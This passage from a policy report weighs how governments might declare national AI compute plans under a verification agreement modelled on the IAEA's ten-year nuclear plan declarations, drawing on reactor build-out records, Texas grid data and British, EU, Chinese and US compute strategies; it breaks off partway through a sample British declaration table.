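The most direct testimony from other countries comes from a survey by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. In *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, Rockwood (2018) analysed answers from 20 states and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority. Twelve of the states had extensive fuel cycles, five had a research reactor but no working power reactors, and three had little or no nuclear activity.

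Only one of the 20 states sampled (5 percent) called the ten-year declaration challenging, and the report doesn't name the state or explain the difficulty. The centre didn't pick the 20 at random, but even if it had, the true share among all states could plausibly be as high as a quarter.

The lack of complaints is consistent with either detailed or vague plans. Officials in a country with a detailed, approved energy programme can copy the relevant parts in a morning, and officials who write one general sentence need even less time. The survey covered effort and problems, so it can't distinguish between these cases. It does suggest that the clause is not much of a burden, which makes it harder to explain by paperwork alone why Germany and Brazil wanted to delete it in 1996.

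Other articles of the Protocol caused much more trouble than the one on ten-year plans. More than half of the states with extensive fuel cycles had difficulty collecting information on research without nuclear material and on places that had never dealt with inspectors, such as equipment factories. Four states mentioned difficulty with the quarterly export reports. Officials had to find university departments and companies that had never heard of the Protocol, then explain what counted. By contrast, whoever writes a ten-year plan usually works in, or close to, the office that approved it.

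General criticism of a state's declarations is poor evidence about its ten-year plan. When the IAEA complains that declarations are late or incomplete, the fault may be a missing laboratory or an unreported export. Whether a plan arrives on time also doesn't show how useful its contents are. One state in the survey met with the IAEA in a working group for several years until the agency had confirmed the quality of the state's declarations. This shows that the agency presses for better declarations, but not that it found fault with the state's plans.

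The protocol for EU countries without nuclear weapons lets a state hand several of its reporting duties to Euratom, including the one for ten-year plans. Four of the nine EU states in the survey had such an arrangement. The European Commission collects the information and submits the report to the IAEA, while the state stays responsible for its accuracy. This may make the entries more uniform, but it also means that the people who answer the IAEA's first questions may not be the people who wrote the plan.

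### What governments ask companies for

*Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025), by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains to British companies and laboratories what they must report. For each development, ONR asks, in nearly the same words as the IAEA's guidelines, for a "brief statement" of intended results, dates and locations.

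The sample entries in the British guidance also come from the IAEA. British officials changed little except the dates and the country, so a new power station in the fictional Ruritania became one in "the Western part of England". The guidance therefore sets the same standard as the IAEA's model, but it does not show how detailed real British entries are.

The British regulator differs from the IAEA on early plans. A flowchart in its guidance treats planned activities as reportable whether the authorities have approved them or they "are waiting for approval". The text later in the guidance mentions only approved plans. A company that follows the flowchart will tell the regulator about a project that ministers might still reject. The regulator may then leave the project out when it compiles the national declaration, so the British government could know considerably more than it declares to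 the IAEA.

It also collects information from every organisation that might have something to declare, by having each one work through the flowchart. A ministry could instead have written the whole plan from its own files. This supports the earlier suggestion that a government can learn about its own industry by having to report on it, at least where it chooses to ask widely.

One passage in the guidance could discourage companies from giving detail. It says the United Kingdom has agreed to let the IAEA visit all locations on which it provides information under Article 2, but the British protocol's list of places open to inspectors omits the ten-year plans. A cautious company that believed the guidance might prefer to write "western England" until it had to name a specific site.

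Myanmar asks its organisations for the same things, but only for plans that the nuclear regulatory authorities have approved, while the IAEA includes plans approved by any office responsible for long-range planning. A regulator normally licenses a particular plant, often years after a ministry has adopted the programme that includes it. Organisations that took Myanmar's wording literally would report their plans late, or not at all if the programme never reached licensing. Small changes in translation or drafting can unintentionally narrow the duty to report.

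### Whether the detail is new

Even a precise declaration adds little to what the IAEA knows if the same facts are already public. The Hiroshima Report, a regular assessment of countries' nuclear policies, notes that the major countries promoting nuclear energy have already published medium- or long-term plans, including plans to build power stations. It expresses more concern about states that carry out nuclear activities without publishing plans, citing Israel, North Korea and Syria as examples.

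None of those three had an additional protocol in force when the report appeared, so none had to give the IAEA a ten-year plan. The clause therefore tends to cover governments that already publish a good deal, and to miss some whose plans would be most revealing. Some states presumably have a protocol but no detailed public plan, and for them the declaration could be the best single source.

The American draft suggests that a declaration can be more detailed than a national strategy without containing many secrets. It lists a heap-leaching project in Cibola County, New Mexico, which no energy strategy would do. But reactor permits and much of the NRC's correspondence with companies are public records, and the GAO's finding of no apparent damage is consistent with the list being drawn largely from such material. The IAEA probably gained most from having everything in one place. Ogden notes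 that journalists made a similar point in 2009, when they called the list a "one-step guide" for anyone wanting details of American nuclear sites.

When a state compiles public facts, the result can be very useful to a verifier with a small staff, because analysts don't have to search the records of several agencies. The state also becomes answerable for what it compiles. The IAEA can ask a government to explain its own entry for a reactor's start date, whereas a newspaper can get the date wrong without consequence.

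In 1997 nine countries with civil plutonium programmes, including the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Japan, agreed on guidelines that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/549. Each promised to publish its civil plutonium holdings every year, and occasionally short statements of its strategy for nuclear power and used fuel and its general plans for managing the plutonium. The commitment is voluntary, and inspectors don't check whether a country follows its stated strategy.

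A public statement of this kind can still be quite testable. In July 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that the country would reduce its stock of separated plutonium, then about 47 tonnes, and would not let it grow beyond that level. The policy set no timetable for the reduction, but because it gave a number, anyone could see that Japan had broken the commitment if it later published a figure of 49 tonnes. The 14 American entries on used-fuel stores list sites and companies but contain nothing that a reader could test in the same way.

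### What a study with access would count

The IAEA has the evidence to settle most of this. It receives well under 200 ten-year declarations or updates a year. If each took an hour to read and code, one person could finish a year's worth in about a month, and a second person could code them again as a check.

Researchers would first have to separate states by the size of their nuclear programmes. "Nothing to declare" is a complete and accurate answer from a country with no reactors and no plans for any, so counting it as vague would make declarations look worse than they are. The same answer would be a serious omission from a country that has just chosen a site for its first power station.

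For the remaining entries, they could record whether each one gives a place, a date, a size and a responsible organisation. They would also need to record how often a state updates an entry after its plans have publicly changed, because an old entry may look precise and be wrong. Letters between the IAEA and the state matter too, because a one-line plan followed by a detailed reply to a question would support the Secretariat's view that a short declaration is only a starting point.

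The researchers would need to count separately how many entries contained new information. Suppose they found 400 entries with real content, and 300 of them, or 75 percent, named a site. If 270 of those sites had already appeared in public documents by the date of the declaration, only 30 entries, or 7.5 percent of the total, would have identified a site that the IAEA couldn't have found elsewhere. Both sides of the dispute could then be right, since the declarations would be specific but would mostly repeat public information.

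The same measurement would include timing. Australia would be a good test because it has no nuclear power stations, so a plan involving new reactors would stand out. In September 2021 it announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and in March 2023 it published a timetable that began with at least three American submarines from the early 2030s. If the March decision was an approved plan within the meaning of the clause, Australia had to declare it by 15 May 2024, fourteen months after making it public, but was free to tell the IAEA sooner. Comparing the dates of Australia's entries with the dates of its announcements would show how much earlier than the public, if at all, the IAEA learned of each step.

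The IAEA could publish a table showing what share of entries gave a date or a site, split by whether the state has power reactors. The table would not need to name any state or describe any plan, and it would give negotiators of any future agreement on AI compute a much better idea of what governments write when a treaty requires only "general plans".

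## How well official plans predict what is built

Declared sites and dates are useful for a consistency check only if honest governments roughly follow their plans. If most honest governments depart from their plans, a mismatch is a poor reason for suspicion.

Many official plans prove wrong, usually because less is built than planned. From 2011 through 2020, operators connected only about a third as many reactors as the nuclear industry had listed in 2010. Recent estimates for American data centers range from about a third to a half. The causes are mostly ordinary, such as money, politics and grid connections, so a verifier can infer little when a state builds less than it declared. Building more than planned is rarer and deserves more attention.

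### Reactors on the 2010 list

In April 2010 the world had 439 operable reactors and 52 under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, used these figures in a paper on the NPT. Companies and governments planned to build at least 143 more reactors over the next eight to ten years. To count as planned, a reactor needed approvals, funding or a major commitment, and most were supposed to be running within eight years. The institute accepted that some projects might fall through but considered this the firmest prediction available.

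Reactors under construction and planned reactors totaled 195. The yearly totals in the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2021) add up to 63 new grid connections from 2011 through 2020, or 32 percent of 195. Including all five connections from 2010 raises the share only to 35 percent.

Builders poured the first concrete for 70 reactors from 2010 through 2020, so at least 73 of the 143 planned reactors, more than half, had not started construction. Closures offset most of the new connections, and the number of operating reactors rose from 441 to 442 in ten years.

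The results differed widely between countries:

| Country | Under construction or planned, April 2010 | Connected, 2011–2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57 | 37 | 65 percent |
| Russia | 24 | 10 | 42 percent |
| South Korea | 12 | 5 | 42 percent |
| India | 24 | 3 | 13 percent |
| World | 195 | 63 | 32 percent |

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 explains part of the shortfall. The institute had warned that a major accident could quickly change the outlook. Japan had planned 13 reactors and connected none to the grid, and its operating fleet shrank from 54 to 33. But India fell short by 21 reactors even though its government continued to favour expansion. A verifier that applied the same worldwide discount to every plan would have greatly underestimated construction in China and overestimated it in India.

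Some entries in the American draft declaration of 2009 are now old enough to check. The Tennessee Valley Authority connected Watts Bar 2 in June 2016, three years after the date in the draft. The enrichment plant at Eunice opened in June 2010, about nine months late. The two Bellefonte reactors are still unfinished, and the government never built the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, which it had hoped would be running in 2021. Nothing suggests that officials wrote any of these entries in bad faith.

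Short-term forecasts can also be wrong. The IAEA's 2021 edition listed two reactors as scheduled for connection that year, one in Finland and one in Russia. Neither connected in 2021, but six reactors that were not on the list did. The IAEA relies on national correspondents for these data. Of the 67 reactors it listed as planned at the end of 2020, only one had an expected construction start date.

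The meaning of "planned" has changed too. In 2010 the World Nuclear Association expected most planned reactors to operate within eight years. The late-2025 version of the association's *Emerging Nuclear Energy Countries* allows 15 years, which in 2010 was the period for the weaker category of "proposed" reactors. The IAEA counts a reactor as planned only once someone has applied for a construction licence. Two governments could therefore honestly declare very different numbers of planned reactors, and an AI agreement would need to define a planned data center carefully.

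### Countries planning their first reactor

Countries building their first reactors matter most to inspectors, because a new programme brings new people, equipment and material under safeguards. According to the institute, eight countries without an operating reactor had relatively firm plans in 2010 for a total of 17 reactors. By the end of 2020, two of the 17 were connected to the grid, one in Belarus and one in the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were still building their remaining units, and Turkey was also building. Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Vietnam had not started construction.

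Bangladesh, which was not among the eight, had only "proposed" reactors in 2010. By 2020 it was building two and was ahead of five countries whose plans had been firmer. In late 2025 the World Nuclear Association still listed Kazakhstan's and Vietnam's reactors as planned and Indonesia's as proposed, while Thailand's plans were provisional.

Broader expressions of interest are even weaker evidence of what will be built. *Ready for nuclear energy?* (Jewell 2011) records that in July 2009 the IAEA counted 52 countries interested in building a first nuclear power plant. From 2011 through 2020, only Iran, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates connected a first reactor to the grid, and Iran's was already under construction in 2010.

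Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, compared the industry's list of over 30 possible newcomers to nuclear power with actual projects and found four countries building, all with delays and financial difficulties. Three of the four relied on Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, and a South Korean company was building the fourth country's reactors. Jordan's agreement with Rosatom came to nothing without a substantial offer of Russian money. The researchers want Germany to oppose support for new nuclear countries, so their description of other plans as vague may be ungenerous, but their count of four agrees with the IAEA's data.

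This suggests that an analyst should look for financing before taking a plan seriously. Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, studied 79 countries that had a large enough electricity grid and had at some time expressed interest in nuclear power, 34 of which had it. From 1950 to 2018, countries were more likely to connect a first sizable reactor if they had large economies, fast-growing demand for electricity, a need to import energy and good relations with a major supplier. Nuclear accidents had only a minor effect. An analyst could use such facts to estimate how likely a plan is to succeed without relying on the government's own account.

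Even a plant under construction may never open. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Austria, the Philippines, Poland and Cuba all began building nuclear plants that never started up, and the Austrian and Philippine plants were basically complete. Plans can also shrink but keep the same name. In May 2022, officials in Uzbekistan announced a site for two reactors of 1,200 megawatts each. Two years later, according to BMK, Austria's climate ministry, Rosatom announced a contract in the same region for six small reactors with a total of 330 megawatts, a cut of 86 percent. A declaration of "a new nuclear power station in Jizzakh" would have fitted both versions.

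### Requests for power in Texas

The grid operator ERCOT, which serves most of Texas, has some of the best evidence on data centers because it has had to decide how far to believe their developers. A company that wants power for a large site applies to a local transmission company, which passes the request to ERCOT. In ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025), forecasters compared earlier requests with results and worked out three corrections:

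| What ERCOT compared | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requested and actual start | Large projects due in 2022–2024 | 180 days late on average |
| Requested and peak power | Data centers due in 2022–2024, without cryptocurrency sites | 49.8 percent of the request on average |
| Projects promised and started | Projects due in 2024 without a signed contract | 55.4 percent drawing power |

Projects in the last group needed only a letter from an officer of the transmission company vouching for them. For a 1,000-megawatt data center backed by such a letter, the corrections give an expected 276 megawatts, starting six months late. With a signed contract and a financial commitment, they give an expected 498 megawatts.

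The forecast doesn't give the number of projects behind these averages. A data center that draws half its requested power may still be filling up, or its owner may have asked for more than it needed, so a verifier who took the 49.8 percent to mean that half the building was missing would look for the wrong thing.

A year later, the requests had grown far too large for these corrections. In officials' base forecast, peak demand rose from about 98,000 megawatts in 2026 to 111,000 in 2032. Adding the new sites reported by transmission companies raised the 2032 figure to almost 368,000, according to Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026). ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in June that few market participants found that figure credible.

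ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two ways to replace the forecast figure. One was to measure what share of the computing projects due by March 2026 had started drawing power, and discount the rest accordingly. The other was to count projects by how far they had advanced, using a new procedure called Batch Zero. ERCOT recommended the second, and the regulator adopted it on 18 June. ERCOT expected roughly 100 or more of the over 450 gigawatts requested to be mature enough to include or study, and would defer the rest to a later round.

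Applying the 2025 corrections for uncontracted data centers to all 450 gigawatts would still leave about 124 gigawatts, more than the state's peak demand in 2026. A discount based on past projects is too small when the new requests are much more speculative than the old ones. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) explains that this happens partly because developers apply at several sites while deciding where to build. If a ministry added up such requests for its national declaration, it would count some data centers two or three times.

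Little of the requested power is in use so far. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tally of ERCOT's figures, reports that in March 2026, out of about 410,000 megawatts requested, ERCOT had approved 9,042 to switch on and had observed 3,883 in operation. Less than 1 percent of the requested power was therefore in use, but this doesn't indicate failure because most of the projects are due in later years. The share of approved power in use, 43 percent, is a fairer measure. It overstates everyday use, however, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating site at its highest consumption so far.

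Developers can also miss their dates because of decisions they don't control. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-center connections to the ERCOT grid. Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the energy analysts BNEF warned the accompanying audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-center load. Electricity supply is another limit. Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80 percent of new large users seeking connection to lack matching power generation in 2030.

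### Estimates for the whole country and the world

National estimates are rougher. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported an estimate, based on thousands of planned facilities, that about 35 percent of announced American data-center capacity may be built. The article didn't name the source, so the figure deserves limited weight. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule.

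In June 2026, the investment bank Jefferies found that builders had started on only half the US data center capacity due that year, according to the Russian trade report *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026). Large data centers usually take more than six months to build, so most of the other half was unlikely to open on time. Some projects will never open. Cancellations doubled in the third quarter of 2026, when developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

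Data-center capacity can grow very quickly even when most announced projects are late or fail, so these figures don't mean that the industry is shrinking. The property company CBRE reported record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent of data-center space vacant in the main American markets (Vincent, 2026).

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projects that data centers worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. The agency also warns that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. A thousand terawatt-hours a year is an average of 114 gigawatts. ERCOT (2026) told an industry meeting that Texas alone had requests for about 438 gigawatts in May 2026, about 89 percent of it for data centers.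 Even if those data centers ran at half their requested power, they would use 195 gigawatts, far more than the agency projects for the whole world.

### A Chinese target and two British computers

Developers' requests are a poor guide to what governments would declare, because a company can withdraw a request at little cost. Official targets are a closer comparison.

In October 2023 six Chinese government bodies set a target of more than 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. By official count the country had about 230 exaflops at the end of 2023 and 280 a year later. It had added 50 in 2024 and needed only about 20 more in 2025, so it very probably met the target by its own measure.

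Outsiders would have struggled to follow the count, however. Officials put the part of this capacity intended for AI at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, but in August 2025 the industry ministry put it at 788 exaflops for the middle of that year. Operators are very unlikely to have added almost eight times their existing AI capacity in six months. Most of the increase seems to come from counting calculations at a lower precision, which AI chips can do several times faster. A verifier that compared the two figures without checking their units would have inferred a huge undeclared expansion.

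Britain's targets were smaller and easier to observe. In 2023 the government announced that Isambard-AI, an AI supercomputer in Bristol, would open in summer 2024. A small first phase ran that year, but the full machine opened in July 2025, about a year late.

The government also announced a larger supercomputer for Edinburgh in October 2023. A new government shelved it in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Suppose Britain had been declaring its compute plans on the IAEA's timetable, with an update each May for the previous calendar year, and had sent nothing early. The verifier would have learned in May 2024 that the project existed, in May 2025 that it had been shelved, and in May 2026 that it had been revived. The declaration on file would have been wrong for about 20 of the 24 months between May 2024 and May 2026, even though officials had met every deadline.

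### Building too little and building too much

The verifier needs to know how much more often dishonest states depart from their plans than honest ones do. Suppose again that 2 percent of states have a secret programme, and that 60 percent of honest states and 70 percent of dishonest ones build much less than they declared. A shortfall then raises the estimated probability that a state has a secret programme from 2 percent to only 2.3 percent, which would hardly justify writing to the state about it.

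Now suppose that 5 percent of honest states and 40 percent of dishonest ones have more chips than their declared data centers could hold. Observing such a surplus raises the estimated probability that a state is dishonest to 14 percent. The percentages are invented, but the record of plans supports the direction. Honest builders often delay or cancel projects, but far fewer of them build a large facility without announcing it first.

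Building more than was declared can still be innocent, particularly for compute. According to ERCOT, developers can now build large data centers faster than grid planners can study and approve the power lines for them. In 2024 the American company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in about four months. A government that had declared its national plans the previous winter could honestly have left that site out. Requiring advance notice of additions, as the chemical industry's five-day rule does, would remove much of this problem.

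Projects that are declared but never built cause a different problem, because they leave room for hidden projects, just as padded figures do. A state that declared 2 gigawatts in good faith but completed only 1 would have room for 500,000 chips at undeclared sites. The IAEA's rule that earlier entries still hold if a later declaration doesn't mention them would make this worse. A compute agreement could instead require the state to confirm each unfinished project every year, and delete any that it does not confirm.

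### Megawatts, chips and capability

A state can also keep to its plan exactly and still surprise the verifier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that held for two years, the cost would fall 169-fold, and an operator that could afford to run 1,000 copies of an AI system at the start could run 169,000 equally capable copies for the same money.

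A 169-fold fall in cost doesn't make a data center 169 times as powerful, since cost includes more than electricity and the estimate is more about using models than training them. Part of the fall also comes from better software, which a count of hardware doesn't include. But if the state had declared 100 megawatts and stayed at that level, the verifier's records would show no change.

Megawatts are still the easiest unit to compare with power connections and buildings, and the alternatives also have flaws. A chip count doesn't distinguish old chips from new ones. Calculations per second account for better chips, but only if everyone uses the same numerical precision, which was the difficulty with the Chinese figures. A benchmark score comes closest to measuring what governments worry about, but it describes a model, which an operator can change overnight.

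A sensible declaration would give megawatts and the number and type of chips expected. The verifier could then calculate computing capacity the same way for every state, much as Iran's enrichment plan combined the number of centrifuges with the output of each. No measure of hardware would capture progress in software, so the verifier would have to track that separately and perhaps lower its thresholds as software improves.

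### How far ahead a plan is worth reading

Ten years is a reasonable horizon for reactors. According to the IAEA, median construction time was 68 months for reactors connected to the grid in 2011–2015 and 93 months in the following period, so a reactor due to connect within five years is normally already under construction. Developers can plan and build a data center in a fraction of that time. A ten-year compute plan written in December 2016 would have come six months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

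Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, who prepared a ten-year forecast of data-center demand for ERCOT, write that utilities and grid managers have had serious difficulty producing forecasts they can defend.

By a rough calculation, declared megawatts stop being a useful guide to future compute after about five years. Suppose the work that chips do per watt doubles every one and a half to three years, but nobody knows the exact rate in advance. A megawatt of new chips will then do two to four times as much work as today after three years, and ten to a hundred times as much after ten. The record of data-center plans suggests that builders may complete anywhere from a third of the declared capacity to all of it, a threefold range. Uncertainty about how much work a megawatt can do reaches the same size at around five years and keeps growing.

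Figures for AI compute are worth collecting for the next two or three years but have very little value for year ten. A longer horizon still makes sense for large sites and dedicated power stations, because they take longer to build and limit what a state can do later. States could also report each project's stage, such as land purchased, power contract signed or construction started. The Texas regulator based its planning on project maturity rather than past success rates, and in nuclear power, financing was a better sign that a plant would be built than an announcement was.

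Defenders of long plans reasonably reply that yearly updates make early mistakes informative. Suppose a state declares 2 gigawatts for 2027 through 2030 and imports 250,000 chips a year. It would have 1 million chips by the end, exactly what 2 gigawatts can power, so under the original plan the verifier would have no reason to question the imports. If an update at the end of 2029 cuts the programme to 1.2 gigawatts, however, that is enough for only 600,000 chips. The state has already imported 750,000 by then, so the verifier can ask where the other 150,000 will go.

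Over several years, the revisions also create a track record for each state. If a government has completed about half of its declared capacity three years in a row, the verifier can expect about half again and look into a year when it completes nearly everything. A government could exploit this by exaggerating its plans for years so that large gaps between plans and construction look normal. It would then have to invent projects with sites, power contracts and construction dates, and explain to the verifier each year why they had failed.

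## What a government could declare about its national compute

Companies decide where most AI data centers go, how large they are and which chips they hold, and in many countries they can do so without telling a national ministry. Sceptics therefore doubt that most governments have a national buildout plan to declare. If they are right, governments required to declare one would mostly relabel strategy documents as declarations.

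### Germany's objection and private plans

The IAEA's member states argued over a similar problem in the 1990s. In December 1995, Germany told the Board that much of its nuclear work had no central planner. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it also asked which information a state had to supply in every case and which it had to supply only if it knew it. In October 1996, Germany proposed that states should automatically report only work that was under way or planned with government involvement.

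Germany proposed the article on research, but its distinction between public and private work also covered planned work.

The United States and most other speakers opposed weaker duties for private research. But the committee accepted a German argument, also relevant to data centers, that ordinary business regulation, such as industrial safety rules, did not give a government enough authority to obtain the information the IAEA wanted. For example, an official who can order a laboratory to repair its ventilation can't necessarily order it to explain what it will study next year.

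But the IAEA's Secretariat had opened that October debate by pointing out that a state that joins an agreement undertakes to bring its laws into line with it, and can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking it. By January 1997 Germany was making a similar point, with Spain's support. Governments could therefore have given themselves the power to collect private plans, but chose not to for the ten-year clause.

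It is less clear what they chose instead. The Secretariat had removed purely private plans from the draft, but in its 2004 guidelines the IAEA asks for "all general government and private sector plans approved by the appropriate authorities".

The two are consistent if a ministry's approval turns a private plan into a national one. The final wording allows this reading, since it mentions approval but not ownership. A reluctant state could still cite the drafting history, point out that the guidelines are only advice, and leave private plans out. This seldom matters for nuclear plants, which need a government licence anyway, but it could determine whether most planned data-center capacity is declared.

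### Which approval counts

A data center may need several kinds of official consent, and none of them closely resembles a ministry's approval of a nuclear programme. Suppose a company wants to open a 100-megawatt site on 1 October 2029, and the state declares newly approved plans on the IAEA's timetable, by 15 May for the previous calendar year:

| Approval | Granted | Declaration due | Notice before opening |
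|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 20 March 2027 | 15 May 2028 | 16½ months |
| Planning permission | 10 January 2028 | 15 May 2029 | 4½ months |
| Public funding | Never, as the project is private | Never | None |
| Export licence for the chips | 5 February 2029 | 15 May 2030 | None, 7½ months late |

Depending on the approval chosen, the verifier learns about the site more than a year before it opens, after it opens, or not at all.

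The most familiar candidate is planning permission, which usually comes from a local council that examines the building, the traffic and the noise of the backup generators. But the IAEA defines "appropriate authorities" as government offices with long-range planning responsibilities, and a council that rules on one application at a time doesn't fit. If an AI agreement copied this definition, a state could truthfully say that no appropriate authority had approved any of its private data centers.

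A grid connection agreement gives a project's power in megawatts and often comes early. However, the network company that grants the connection may be private, so its approval isn't always a government approval. If a state declared every connection request, the evidence from Texas suggests it would overwhelm the verifier with projects that will never be built.

Public funding is the clearest sign that a project belongs to a national plan, but a declaration limited to publicly funded projects would leave out most of the industry unless tax relief counts as funding. Many American states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment. The Additional Protocol negotiations offer some precedent for a broad reading. In January 1997 the chairman of Committee 24 agreed with Britain that the article on government-backed research covered all work linked in any way to the state. If negotiators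 read an AI clause the same way, tax relief alone could bring many large American sites into the declaration.

An export licence can identify the chips, their number and the buyer, which no other approval normally does. But the exporting country grants it, and the ten-year clause covers only plans approved by authorities in the declaring state. A US licence for chips going to a data center in Abu Dhabi would therefore not bring that data center under the UAE's declaration. A company that installs American chips in Texas needs no export licence at all, so this test would also miss much of the construction in the United States, which has the largest AI industry.

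Drafters could avoid choosing by listing several approvals and requiring the state to declare any project above a size threshold once it receives the first of them. In the example, the state would have to declare the site once the company had its grid connection. The state would also have to report each project's stage, so that the verifier could set speculative projects aside.

### Four plans and how much of them governments control

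The United Kingdom, the European Union, China and the United States all have documents that officials could use to begin a declaration. Their contents vary a good deal:

| | Main document | Horizon | Quantities | Locations | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Compute Roadmap, July 2025 | To 2030 | At least 6 GW of AI-capable data centers needed; 420 AI exaflops of public research computing | Five "AI Growth Zones" named by January 2026, plus public supercomputer sites | Policy paper |
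| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Five to seven years | At least three times today's data-center capacity; up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | 19 smaller public "AI factories"; gigafactory sites left to a competition | Policy paper, with a regulation of January 2026 on gigafactories |
| China | Fifteenth five-year plan, March 2026 | 2026–2030 | No compute total among the headline indicators | Eight hub regions, set by earlier policy | Approved by the legislature to guide ministries and provinces |
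| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None stated | No national total | Four Energy Department sites, chosen separately | Presidential strategy |

Britain's figure of 6 gigawatts is a forecast of need rather than a plan. The government published it without approving the data centers that would supply that capacity. Each of the five growth zones should reach at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and at least one should exceed 1,000 megawatts. If the zones only just meet these targets, they will supply about 3 gigawatts in total, and the location of the other 3 is undecided.

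The British government directly controls only a small part of the country's compute. Its research computers had about 21 AI exaflops in mid-2025, nearly all from Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 chips. Twenty times that capacity would take about 109,000 of the same chips, which at 2 kilowatts each would draw about 218 megawatts, or under 4 percent of the 6 gigawatts. Newer chips would need less. In early 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted about 140 data-center projects from private developers that together sought around 50 gigawatts from the grid, eight times the roadmap's forecast of what the country needs.

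The public part of the European plan is more definite. Five gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 chips and draw 1 gigawatt. European data centers used roughly 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 8 gigawatts, so tripling that would add about 16 gigawatts. The gigafactories would account for around 6 percent of this growth, and private partners would own a large part of them.

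The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories in 2025, covering 60 sites in 16 countries and at least 3 million chips, six times as many as five gigafactories would hold. Until officials choose the winners, an accurate declaration could give either "up to five sites" or a list of all 60, and a verifier would not know from either where to look. The Commission would also have to agree with member states on who declares what, as Euratom and its members do for nuclear plans, because member states and their local authorities handle planning permission.

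China comes closest to having a national plan in the nuclear sense. Its fifteenth five-year plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, calls for a nationally integrated computing network. Under an earlier policy, officials steer construction to eight hub regions, which they wanted to supply at least 60 percent of new capacity by the end of 2025. The 2023 target of 300 exaflops specified that 35 percent, or 105 exaflops, should be for AI. A verifier could have compared a declaration of that amount with the number of chips in the country, if both sides counted calculations the same way.

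Beijing also has better records of individual projects than Western governments do. Under rules from 2023, any new project expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year needed an energy review before construction. That averages only 570 kilowatts, enough for fewer than 300 AI chips, so officials reviewed practically every serious AI data center. They may also know which chips state-funded projects use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and officials can't enforce that order without checking what each site installs.

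It is hard to say what share of Chinese capacity the state controls. The three big telecoms operators are state-owned and build many data centers, but the private company Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. The state can also veto private projects through an energy review, but this does not mean it plans them.

The American plan contains the least that a government could declare. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes critical infrastructure as one of the plan's several aims. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) applies mainly to the government itself, not to private companies, and sets no national target in megawatts or chips.

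Federal agencies do have projects of their own. In 2025 the Energy Department offered developers land at four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It also announced two supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, one with 100,000 chips and the other with 10,000. Together they would draw about 220 megawatts, or about 2 percent of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners were planning for Stargate, a single private project.

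In the three Western cases, governments directly control only a few percent of the capacity they expect or that companies have announced, so a clause limited to public projects would miss nearly everything a verifier cares about. These governments do have more to declare, because their local councils, network companies and regulators hold a good deal of information about private sites, though no office has yet compiled it.

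### Britain's plan on the IAEA's form

Suppose Britain had to make its first declaration as of 31 December 2025, on a form with columns like the IAEA's. If officials copied the national strategy, they might write this:

| Entry | Stage | General plans | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centers | At least 6 GW of AI-capable capacity needed by 2030 | Mostly private |
| 2 | Data centers | AI Growth Zones of at least 500 MW each by 2030, one of them above 1 GW | Further zones possible |
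| 3 | Public research computing | Twentyfold expansion, to 420 AI exaflops, by 2030 | Includes a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh |

Entry 1 is quite specific compared with many strategies, and it would help a verifier estimate how many inspectors to train, but it would do little for a consistency check. Six gigawatts could power 3 million chips at 2 kilowatts each, so imports of 500,000 chips or 2.5 million would both be consistent with it. Building too little would also be hard to call a contradiction, because a country can need 6 gigawatts and build only 2.

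A declaration by site, using what companies and the government had announced by the end of 2025, would look different:

| Entry | Ref. | Site and owner | Power | Chips | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Loughton, Essex; Nscale, with Microsoft as customer | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW | 23,040 Nvidia GB300 | Chips due from early 2027 |
| 2 | – | Culham, Oxfordshire; growth zone on public land | 100 MW at first, later 500 MW | Not stated | Not stated |
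| 3 | – | Edinburgh; national supercomputer at the university | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

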